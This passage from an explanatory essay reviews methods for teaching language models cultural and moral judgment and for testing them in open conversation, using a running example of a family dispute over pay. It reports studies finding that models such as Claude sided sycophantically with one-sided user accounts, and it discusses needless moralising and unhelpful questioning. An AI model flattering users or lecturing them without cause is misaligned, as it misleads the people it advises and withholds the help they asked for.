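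More recent methods try to correct a model's answers in greater detail. CulFiT (2025) uses multilingual criticism of individual answers, and another 2025 project has models improve their own answers with culture in mind. Lee and colleagues observe that all four methods teach cultural common sense, not how to reason when values conflict. Such training might teach a model that elders often make the decisions in some families, but it would not necessarily help the model understand a cousin who respects her elder and still feels cheated.

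### Training on reasons

If a model learns only that an act is wrong, it has to guess why. In *Pragmatic Inference for Improving Social Reasoning Generalization in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models on the steps that lead from the act to the judgment. They start from the idea in linguistics that people often imply a moral judgment without stating it, and can express the same judgment in many ways. A model that relies on matching wording will therefore keep encountering sentences it doesn't recognise.

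Their method works in four steps, which could apply to "You decided already" like this:

1. Identify the action: the eldest divided the money alone.
2. Work out its consequences: the middle cousin got 300 and had no say.
3. Connect these to a moral foundation and say whether the action upholds or violates it: it may violate fairness.
4. Identify the speaker's attitude: she seems to resent it.

The team used a DeepSeek model to write out these steps for replies from the Moral Integrity Corpus and explain how they led to the human labels. It then trained three small models on up to 23,500 of the explanations to predict whether an annotator would agree with a reply, disagree or be neutral. Models trained on the labels alone often did worse than guessing, which suggests that their training had gone wrong, so models trained on ordinary step-by-step explanations are a fairer comparison. The four-step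 method beat those by roughly 6 to 12 percentage points, reaching an accuracy of 77 per cent at best.

However, the team used only the 26 per cent of examples on which all annotators agreed. This excluded most of the difficult cases, which are the ones people from different cultures are most likely to need help with. The test examples also came from the same collection as the training examples. *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, found that models judged new situations well only when those situations closely resembled training examples. Telling the models which moral foundation was involved did not remove this dependence on similarity. A model trained on quarrels about inheritance might therefore judge another inheritance quarrel well but miss the same unfairness in a cleaning rota.

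The group has since used the four steps to correct replies as well as judge them. Its project page, *Moral Reasoning in Large Language Models*, describes models that identify which foundation a reply violates and then rewrite it. In one example, someone asks whether the man or the woman at a domestic violence centre provides the counselling, and the reply assumes it is the man.

In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2025) trained a model on 680 dilemmas on which people disagree. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote out what utilitarianism, duty-based ethics and virtue ethics would each recommend. The model being trained answered each dilemma several times and was rewarded for choosing the action that the chosen theory recommended and for reasoning in the style of that theory.

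On unseen dilemmas, its score rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism and 0.450 for duty-based ethics. These gains look enormous on a scale from 0 to 1, but the scale can exaggerate them. An and Du first measure how often the model picks the actions each theory recommends. They then turn this raw score, s, into a share:

score for one theory = e^(s/τ) / (the sum of e^(s/τ) for all three theories)

The smaller τ is, the more the formula magnifies differences between raw scores. Suppose τ is 0.1 and the raw scores of three theories change from 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7 to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6. The first theory's final score jumps from 0.16 to 0.79, although its raw score rose by only 0.2. The model learned something that carried over to new dilemmas, but those dilemmas came from the same collection and had the same two-option format, and the model learned Claude's idea of each theory.

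### Rewarding good arguments

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tried to train a model without needing correct answers, by rewarding good arguments. They took 156 dilemmas from four classic works of literature and used a logic program to check that the two duties in each dilemma really conflicted. The model argued each dilemma eight times from the viewpoint of a given moral theory. It then compared its own arguments in pairs, and the training reinforced the winners. Human ratings gave some support for using the model as its own judge. On a separate set of arguments, the untrained model had agreed with human raters about 79 per cent of the time when it had a clear preference.

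| What the researchers measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more consistent, but its judgment did not improve. It also used "must" and "should" more often, and "because" and "though" less often. A designer who measured only consistency would have counted the training as a success. In the cousins' dispute, such a model might confidently tell both the eldest and the middle cousin that they were right.

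### Learning from what people do

People don't always act on the values they express, so a model might learn more by watching what they do. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a program a reward function, a formula that scores each situation, and lets it find behaviour that gets a high score. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with people's behaviour and estimates what values would explain it.

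Oliveira, Li and colleagues tried this with a cooking game in *Culturally-attuned AI* (*PLOS ONE*, 2025). Each player had a minute to make as many onion soups as possible. The left-hand player had onions close to the stove, while the right-hand player, secretly a computer, had to walk much further and kept calling for help. The left-hand player could put an onion on a bridge between the two kitchens, but lost time by doing so.

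All 300 players lived in the United States, and 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. In the first round, Latino players shared on average 0.24 onions for every soup they delivered, and White players shared 0.14. The difference was statistically significant, but the standard deviation within each group was more than twice the gap between the averages. The groups also differed in gender, which Oliveira and colleagues name as another possible influence on sharing. Women made up 78 per cent of the White players and 52 per cent of the Latino players.

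For each group, a program then estimated a reward function from 18 numbers describing the game, such as the player's position and whether there was an onion on the bridge. It started with a guess at the function, trained an artificial player to earn as much reward as possible, and compared that player's behaviour with the group's. If people put onions on the bridge more often than the artificial player did, the program raised the reward for doing so and trained the player again.

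The artificial player trained on Latino data valued the other player having the resource 27% as much as having it itself, compared with 8% for the one trained on White data. The researchers then used these values in a different task, in which a program could keep its money or donate some to a poorer program. The program using the values learned from Latino data donated more often. But no people did the donation task, so we don't know whether Latino and White people would differ in the same way. The researchers also decided by hand that an onion in the pot corresponds to money in the bank.

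This last step is the main obstacle to using the method in conversation. In the kitchen, researchers can describe everything that might matter with 18 numbers. For the cousins' supper, they would need a number for whether the eldest consulted anyone, so they would have to solve the problem of noticing what matters before they could use the method.

As in the economic games, researchers have to guess people's reasons. A player who shares an onion might care about the other player, want equal scores or just want the calls for help to stop. These motives lead to the same move in the kitchen but to different advice elsewhere. Oliveira and colleagues mention research in which Maasai men played a trust game differently when the researcher presented it as a local form of gift-giving, so values learned from one version might not apply to the other.

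People's behaviour also depends on what has just happened to them. Players who received help in the second round shared about twice as much afterwards. In *Reinforcement learning of altruistic punishment differs between cultures and across the lifespan*, Guo, Yu and colleagues (2024) found that Chinese participants learned faster than Americans when social feedback encouraged them to punish unfair divisions. An observer who saw only the punishments might mistake this faster learning for a stronger dislike of unfairness. A program that learns from a group's behaviour will also learn the group's prejudices along with its generosity.

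### Comparing the methods

The gains in this table come from different tests, so they do not rank the methods.

| Method | What it needs | Measured result | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a culture | One sentence | Less bias for about three-quarters of 107 countries | Repeats what the model already assumes |
| Examples in the prompt | A few well-chosen cases | Siding with the storyteller fell from 45.3% to 26.8% | Teaches unintended habits |
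| MET | A list of 37 grounds | From 3.5 points worse to 0.8 better | Selects grounds, then ignores them |
| MET-D | 2,500 generated descriptions per language | 0.6 to 4.2 points better | Mentions grounds without weighing them |
| Training on judgements (Delphi) | 1.7 million judgments | 92.8% match with US crowdworkers | Copies the labellers' prejudices and defaults |
| Training on reasons (Liu and colleagues) | Thousands of written explanations | 6 to 12 points better than ordinary step-by-step training | Struggles with unfamiliar situations |
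| Rewarding arguments | 156 dilemmas and no answers | Half as many order-dependent verdicts | Sounds surer without judging better |
| Learning from behaviour | Recorded choices and hand-picked features | Reproduced a difference between two groups | Works only where someone can list what matters |

Apart from Delphi, nearly all the trained models here are small, with at most about 8 billion parameters. A large commercial model may already have most of what this training adds.

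Developers can start with prompts that supply local information, since prompts are easy to correct and users can see what the model was given. Training makes more sense when the model keeps making the same mistake despite having that information. Explanations from people in the relevant community would probably be the best training data, though none of these studies tested them.

### Grasp or stereotype

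All these methods can raise a model's score by teaching it a stereotype. Suppose 70 out of 100 people in a community think that the eldest should divide the money, and the other 30 think that everyone who worked should have a say. The model has to predict each person's view from their description of their family and past disputes.

| | Majority view (70 people) | Minority view (30 people) | All 100 |
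|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before training | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Correct after training | 69 | 9 | 78 |

The overall score rises by 3 points, but accuracy on people with minority views falls from 50 to 30 per cent. The model has learned to ignore what people say about themselves and answer "the eldest". A model that understood the community better would improve on at least one group without getting worse on the other. Builders should therefore report the two groups separately and recruit enough people with minority views to make the result reliable.

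Builders could run this check with existing material. In Lee and colleagues' test, they could separate the Korean characters whose values match typical Korean survey answers from those whose values are unusual. If MET-D helps only with the first group, the model has learned a stereotype of Korean values. In the cooking game, they could show the "Latino" program the first few moves of a Latino player who never shares and see whether it adjusts its prediction.

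Cases with details that can be swapped can also reveal a model's stereotypes. If only the family's nationality changes, the model's first guess may reasonably shift a little. But once the user has explained how her family makes decisions, the nationality should hardly affect the model's answer.

Another way to check what a model has learned is to leave a concept out of its training. A builder could train the model on disputes about shares and broken promises, but remove every example about who gets to decide, then test it on a complaint such as "You decided already". If the model has learned what people care about in such disputes, it should handle the missing concept better than it did before training. If it has only memorised which verdict goes with which kind of story, it will do no better, and may call the split fair because the shares are equal.

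The concept may still have appeared in the model's original training text, so an invented custom makes a cleaner test. The builder might describe a village where whoever lights the communal oven chooses the order of baking, because lighting it means getting up at four. The builder then asks about a woman who lit it at noon, and about a man who got up at four but found it already lit. No stereotype covers this village, so the model has to reason from the custom's purpose. It should conclude that the woman's claim is weak and that the man has some claim even though he didn't light the oven. The builder should also put these questions to people, since they may disagree about how much the man is owed. A model has only a potemkin understanding of the custom if it can explain it perfectly but still gives the woman first choice.

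## Judging a model in open-ended conversation

In an open-domain interaction, nobody sets out the custom, the facts and the question for the model, as a builder does when testing it on an invented village. Suppose the middle cousin uses a chatbot over two days. On Monday she asks it to turn some notes about building materials into a shopping list, and mentions that her diary is empty until April. Later she asks how to record five days' work and 300 in pay for her taxes. On Tuesday she asks for a polite way to tell her eldest cousin that she is too busy for his next job, in March.

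She has not mentioned fairness, the supper or where her family comes from. A model could write the message without noticing that she isn't busy. It could also notice but guess the wrong reason, since she may just want a rest. All four challenges that Mathur and colleagues describe for socially intelligent AI arise here: social concepts are ambiguous, people express them through subtle signals, everyone involved has their own perspective, and a system has to adapt to people as it interacts with them.

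### Labels that nobody chose in advance

Researchers usually ask labellers to choose from a fixed list of labels. Mathur and colleagues doubt that one label or score can represent a quality like rapport across a whole interaction, because people interpret rapport differently and change their minds as they talk. They suggest describing such qualities in ordinary language, with labels that a system can create and adjust.

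Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did something similar with real conversations in *Values in the Wild*. They started with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the reply depended more on judgment than on facts. A Claude model then named the values each reply expressed, without a list to choose from. A value could be any consideration about what is good or right that seemed to guide the reply. For example, if a user complained about a job and Claude suggested using it to learn new skills, that could count as "professional growth".

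The team found 3,307 values, from "helpfulness", which appeared in 23.4 per cent of the conversations, to rare ones such as "filial piety". "Healthy boundaries" and "mutual respect" were disproportionately common in relationship advice. The Indonesian user who thought ChatGPT's advice was American had also received advice about boundaries. The study cannot show whether such advice suited the people who got it.

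When a user showed a value, Claude repeated it in 20.1 per cent of supportive exchanges, 15.3 per cent of those in which it reframed the user's concern, and 1.2 per cent of those in which it strongly resisted. Huang and colleagues leave open whether this repetition is a suitable response to the user or sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising people too readily.

Expressed values show which considerations a model brings up and when, but not whether it has understood the user. Suppose the middle cousin writes that she only wants things to be fair, and the model replies that fairness matters and she should ask for 500. Both messages would get the label "fairness", although she was complaining about having no say. Human reviewers accepted 98.8 per cent of the labels they checked, which suggests the labels are accurate but not that the model understood the user. The labels are also short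 English phrases, so they can hide differences between "fair" and its nearest equivalent in another language. The conversations were with Claude 3 and 3.5 models, which Anthropic has since replaced.

### What people leave out

Most models learn to recognise things that are present in data, but Mathur and colleagues point out that social perception often depends on what is absent, such as an unsaid word or a silence. The middle cousin's message does not thank the eldest for the offer or say when she will be free. Some families would find that omission pointed, while others would not notice it. Typed text also leaves out many cues that a listener would hear, such as a pause a tenth of a second longer than usual, which can suggest reluctance.

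An omission is informative only if people would normally have said something. A builder therefore has to ask people from the relevant community what they would expect in such a message, then write one version with the expected sentence and one without it. If the middle cousin adds "Do ask me again in May", the model should treat a grievance as less likely.

The builder can also put the remark about the empty diary directly before the request for an excuse or 40 messages earlier. A model that spots the contradiction only when the remark and the request are close together has trouble keeping track of a long conversation, which is a different fault from not understanding why someone might invent an excuse.

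Newer models may be better at this. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes a user who asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the user objected. Claude Opus 4.7 said the messages were not clingy, but the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. This is only one example, and the developer chose it.

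### One side of the story

The chatbot hears only from the middle cousin. Without lying, she could leave out that the eldest won the contract. Anthropic looked for signs that Claude accepts one-sided accounts too easily. It sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept one per user, leaving about 639,000. In roughly 6 per cent of them, people asked what they should do in their personal lives. An automated grader found sycophancy in 9 per cent of these requests for guidance and in 25 per cent of those about relationships. Often Claude had agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account.

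Anthropic suggests that pushback is part of the reason. People challenged Claude in 21 per cent of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15 per cent in other areas, and the sycophancy rate was 18 per cent with pushback and 9 per cent without it. But this explains little of the gap, because applying those two rates to relationship conversations gives an overall rate of about 11 per cent, far below 25. Unless pushback has a much stronger effect in relationship conversations, something else must also contribute, and the one-sided story is an obvious candidate.

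Anthropic then trained newer models on invented conversations about relationships. In a test that began with real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance. Anthropic says it changed many other things between the two models, so it cannot tell how much this training helped. The grader also counts frankness and pushing back as good behaviour, but people disagree about how frank an adviser should be.

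A tester can check for one-sidedness by telling the story from both sides, as De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues did. In the eldest's version, his cousin has been cold to him since he gave everyone equal shares, although he could have taken half. The model can sympathise with both cousins, but it should not tell each that the other is to blame. The tester can also ask what each cousin probably thinks the other believes. Mathur and colleagues ask whether a system should represent an interaction with one joint model or a separate one for each person. Either design would have to allow for the eldest thinking he was generous while the middle cousin thinks the eldest knows he wasn't.

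### How the reply affects the relationship

If the model tells the middle cousin that the eldest exploited her, she may repeat it at the next supper. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports a similar effect in experiments. People who read a hypothetical chat with a sycophantic model were 28 per cent less willing to repair a conflict than those who read one with a non-sycophantic model. In live chats the difference was 10 per cent. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which may partly explain the difference.

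The experiments measured what people said they were willing to do, not whether they reconciled. Reconciliation is also not always better, because someone whose relatives keep taking advantage of her may be wise to stay away. Testers should therefore not score a model higher just because more of its users want to apologise.

User satisfaction is also a poor measure, since the middle cousin might be delighted with a one-sided verdict. *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (Mathur, Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 200 American adults and found that they judged agents' social intelligence mainly by observable behaviour. The paper warns that people may credit an agent with social abilities when its underlying skills are limited, or fail to recognise an agent that does well on benchmarks. This makes adaptation harder, because a system that learns from users'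 reactions may learn to seem perceptive without becoming so.

### Guessing the user's culture

A model may answer from one culture's perspective even when the user doesn't mention a culture. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) measures the distance between models' survey answers and those of people in six countries. With no country in the prompt, GPT-5's distance was 87 from the United States and between 187 and 255 from Japan, Iran, India, France and China. Even with a French prompt, its distance was 75 from the United States and 159 from France. DeepSeek V3.1 showed the same pattern.

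The language of the conversation is one imperfect clue, as both *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) acknowledge.

A model's advice also depends on how it takes account of language. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, gave eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, 600 questions from an English-language advice forum. They compared three ways of asking, using twelve languages besides English, and had the models choose between confronting someone, withdrawing, and taking a less direct approach such as mediation.

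| How the model answered | Chose confrontation |
|---|---|
| In English | 34.1% |
| In English, posing as a native speaker of another language | 32.3% |
| In the other language | 28.8% |

Posing as a native speaker produced only about a third of the shift that using the language did. In open-ended advice, it also made replies sound warmer but offer less practical help. So a Korean user who writes in Korean may get different advice from one who writes in English and mentions being Korean. Won and Hu did not ask Korean speakers which advice they preferred, so these results don't show which advice better reflects their views.

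Models can also infer a user's culture from their name. In *Presumed Cultural Identity* (2025), Pawar, Arora and colleagues asked models about food, clothing and traditions, with and without a user's first name, using 900 names from 30 countries. The models often slanted their suggestions towards the culture they associated with the name. When several countries shared a name, the models favoured whichever was better represented in their data. For Jun, the score for slanted answers was about 20 per cent for Japan, 10 per cent for China and 3 per cent for the Philippines. A Filipino user called Jun could therefore get Japanese suggestions. The questions did not cover morality, but models could make the same mistake on moral questions, such as how to divide an inheritance.

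Testers should use more than one type of cue to signal a user's identity. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) signalled Americans' race and gender through names, dialect, past conversations and explicit labels, using 14.8 million requests for advice on health, pay and the law. They recorded how each cue changed the answers compared with no cue. The type of cue mattered more than the group it indicated. The changes had a correlation of about 0.98 when the same type of cue signalled Black and white users, but only about 0.66 when different types signalled the same group.

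This study did not cover cultures outside the United States, but its lesson probably applies to them. If a model's advice changes when the middle cousin gives an Egyptian name, the tester should check whether it changes just as much with any other name. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026), which compared six types of cue, also warns against relying on explicit labels that people rarely use in real conversations. Even if a model correctly guesses someone's country, it can easily be wrong about what they consider fair, because people within a country disagree so much about fairness.

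### When grievances are rare

Test sets often contain about as many conversations with a grievance as without one, but in real use most conversations contain no grievance. Suppose a detector finds 80 per cent of grievances and wrongly flags 10 per cent of conversations without one.

| | Balanced test: 100 with a grievance, 100 without | 50 in 1,000 with a grievance | 7 in 1,000 with a grievance |
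|---|---|---|---|
| True flags | 80 | 40 | About 6 |
| False flags | 10 | 95 | About 99 |
| Share of flags that are right | 89% | 30% | 5% |

The detector is equally good in all three columns. It raises more false flags in real use because there are far more ordinary conversations for it to flag by mistake.

The last column roughly matches how often people ask Claude about relationships. According to Anthropic's figures, 6 per cent of conversations are about personal guidance, and 12 per cent of those are about relationships, which is about 7 in 1,000 of all conversations. Grievances may be more common, because they also come up at work and because requests like Ruth's to shorten an email may not count as guidance.

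With 50 grievances in 1,000 conversations, the detector would have to cut its false alarm rate from 10 to about 4 per cent for half its flags to be right. For nine in ten to be right, it would need a rate below 0.5 per cent. How much a false alarm matters depends on what the model does next. If it only rereads the earlier messages, the user loses nothing. If it lectures the user on fairness, a 10 per cent rate means 95 people in every 1,000 get a lecture they did not need. A model should therefore need much less evidence to reread a conversation than to comment on its fairness.

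### Asking a question as an answer

When a model lacks the decisive fact about a situation, its best response may be to ask for it. In 2023, Valentina Pyatkin and colleagues developed ClarifyDelphi, a system that learned to ask questions about moral situations, such as why somebody had lied to a friend. In training, they rewarded the system for asking questions whose possible answers would lead Delphi to very different judgments.

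Suppose a model puts the chance that the eldest treated the middle cousin unfairly at 10 per cent if the cousins had agreed on equal shares beforehand, and at 80 per cent if they had not. Asking whether they had agreed would be useful because the two possible answers lead to estimates 70 points apart, while asking whether they painted a house or a barn would not change the estimate.

This method can only find questions whose answers affect the verdicts of the system it relies on. Delphi learned mostly from American crowdworkers, so its verdicts might depend little on who is the eldest, even if that settles the matter in the user's family. A builder can deal with this by asking people from different groups which facts would change their minds.

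Questions can also be a nuisance. The middle cousin asked for a short message, and five questions about her childhood would not help her. A question should count in the model's favour only if the answer could change the reply and is not already in the conversation. Timing matters too. One example in the survey of American adults is a home robot that asks a question in the middle of a family argument.

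### An acceptance procedure

Before releasing a model, a builder can run the same conversation in several versions that differ only in the cultural cue. The middle cousin's two days of messages could work like this:

| Cue | What she reveals | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Present | "In our family the eldest settles money matters" | Take the custom into account without assuming she agrees with it |
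| Absent | Nothing about her family | Help without assuming any custom |
| Misleading | A name common in Egypt, then "we always vote on money" | Follow what she said about her family and ignore the name |

The builder should convey each cue in several ways, such as a name, the language or a passing remark. Another version with an irrelevant personal detail shows how much the replies change without good reason. The set also needs many ordinary conversations, including some in which she really is busy in March.

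Reviewers from the affected groups should read each conversation before they see any reply, and note whether they see a possible grievance and whether an adviser should mention it. They should include older relatives who usually make the decisions and younger ones who have to accept them, as well as people who have moved between countries. The builder then calculates four scores and keeps them separate:

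- Missed grievances: how often the model overlooks a grievance that reviewers thought it should mention or ask about.
- Needless moralising: how often it raises a moral problem where reviewers see none.
- Useful questions: how often it asks for a missing fact that would change the advice, with pointless questions counted separately.
- Fit with each group: what share of reviewers in each group would find the reply acceptable.

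On Tuesday, a model might reply to the middle cousin like this:

"Thanks for thinking of me, but I can't take on the job in March."

I've left out the reason so you don't have to invent one. Is there anything about the last job you'd like to raise with him?

The reply does what she asked, accuses nobody and lets her decide whether to discuss the supper. Her answer would also change what the model does next. But reviewers from families where people owe elders an explanation might find the message rude, so a softer refusal with a reason may be better in the version where she says the eldest settles money matters. Other reviewers may think the question intrusive, because she chose a polite excuse to avoid the subject.

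A model that writes only the message may have missed the grievance, or may have noticed it but not raised it because she hadn't. To find out, the tester can copy the conversation and ask the model in the copy what might explain her request.

The builder should set the pass marks before seeing any results, and apply them to each group as well as to the average. If 18 of 20 older reviewers accept a reply but only 9 of 20 younger ones do, a builder who looks only at the average of 68 per cent will miss a serious problem among the younger reviewers. With only 20 reviewers in that group, the true acceptance rate among younger people could easily be anywhere from about 25 to 65 per cent. Measuring how often a model moralises needlessly takes a much larger sample. To be reasonably confident that it does this in fewer than 0.5 per cent of ordinary conversations, the builder would need to see about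 600 of them without a single case.

### What better models could fix

More data and stronger models could remove several of these obstacles. A model could connect remarks 40 messages apart more reliably, raise fewer false alarms and learn that Jun is also a Filipino name. The fall in sycophancy between two versions of Claude suggests that developers can also reduce one-sidedness. Conversations labelled by people from more communities would help a model recognise omissions and polite excuses, because it can't detect that a phrase is missing unless it has learned that people expect it.

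Other facts are not in any training data. Somebody has to tell the model how this family usually divides money. The middle cousin can answer questions, but she may not know why the eldest chose equal shares, and he can't explain his reasons to the model unless he joins the conversation.

Some obstacles would remain even if the model knew every fact and made no mistakes, because people disagree about what it should do. The cousins would still dispute whether five days' work deserves more than one day's. Reviewers would disagree about whether a chatbot should bring up a grievance the user has chosen to hide, and about how many unwanted questions are worth asking to help one person who needed to be asked. More data could show more precisely how many people hold each view, but the builder would still have to choose between the views and explain the choice to the people who lose by it.
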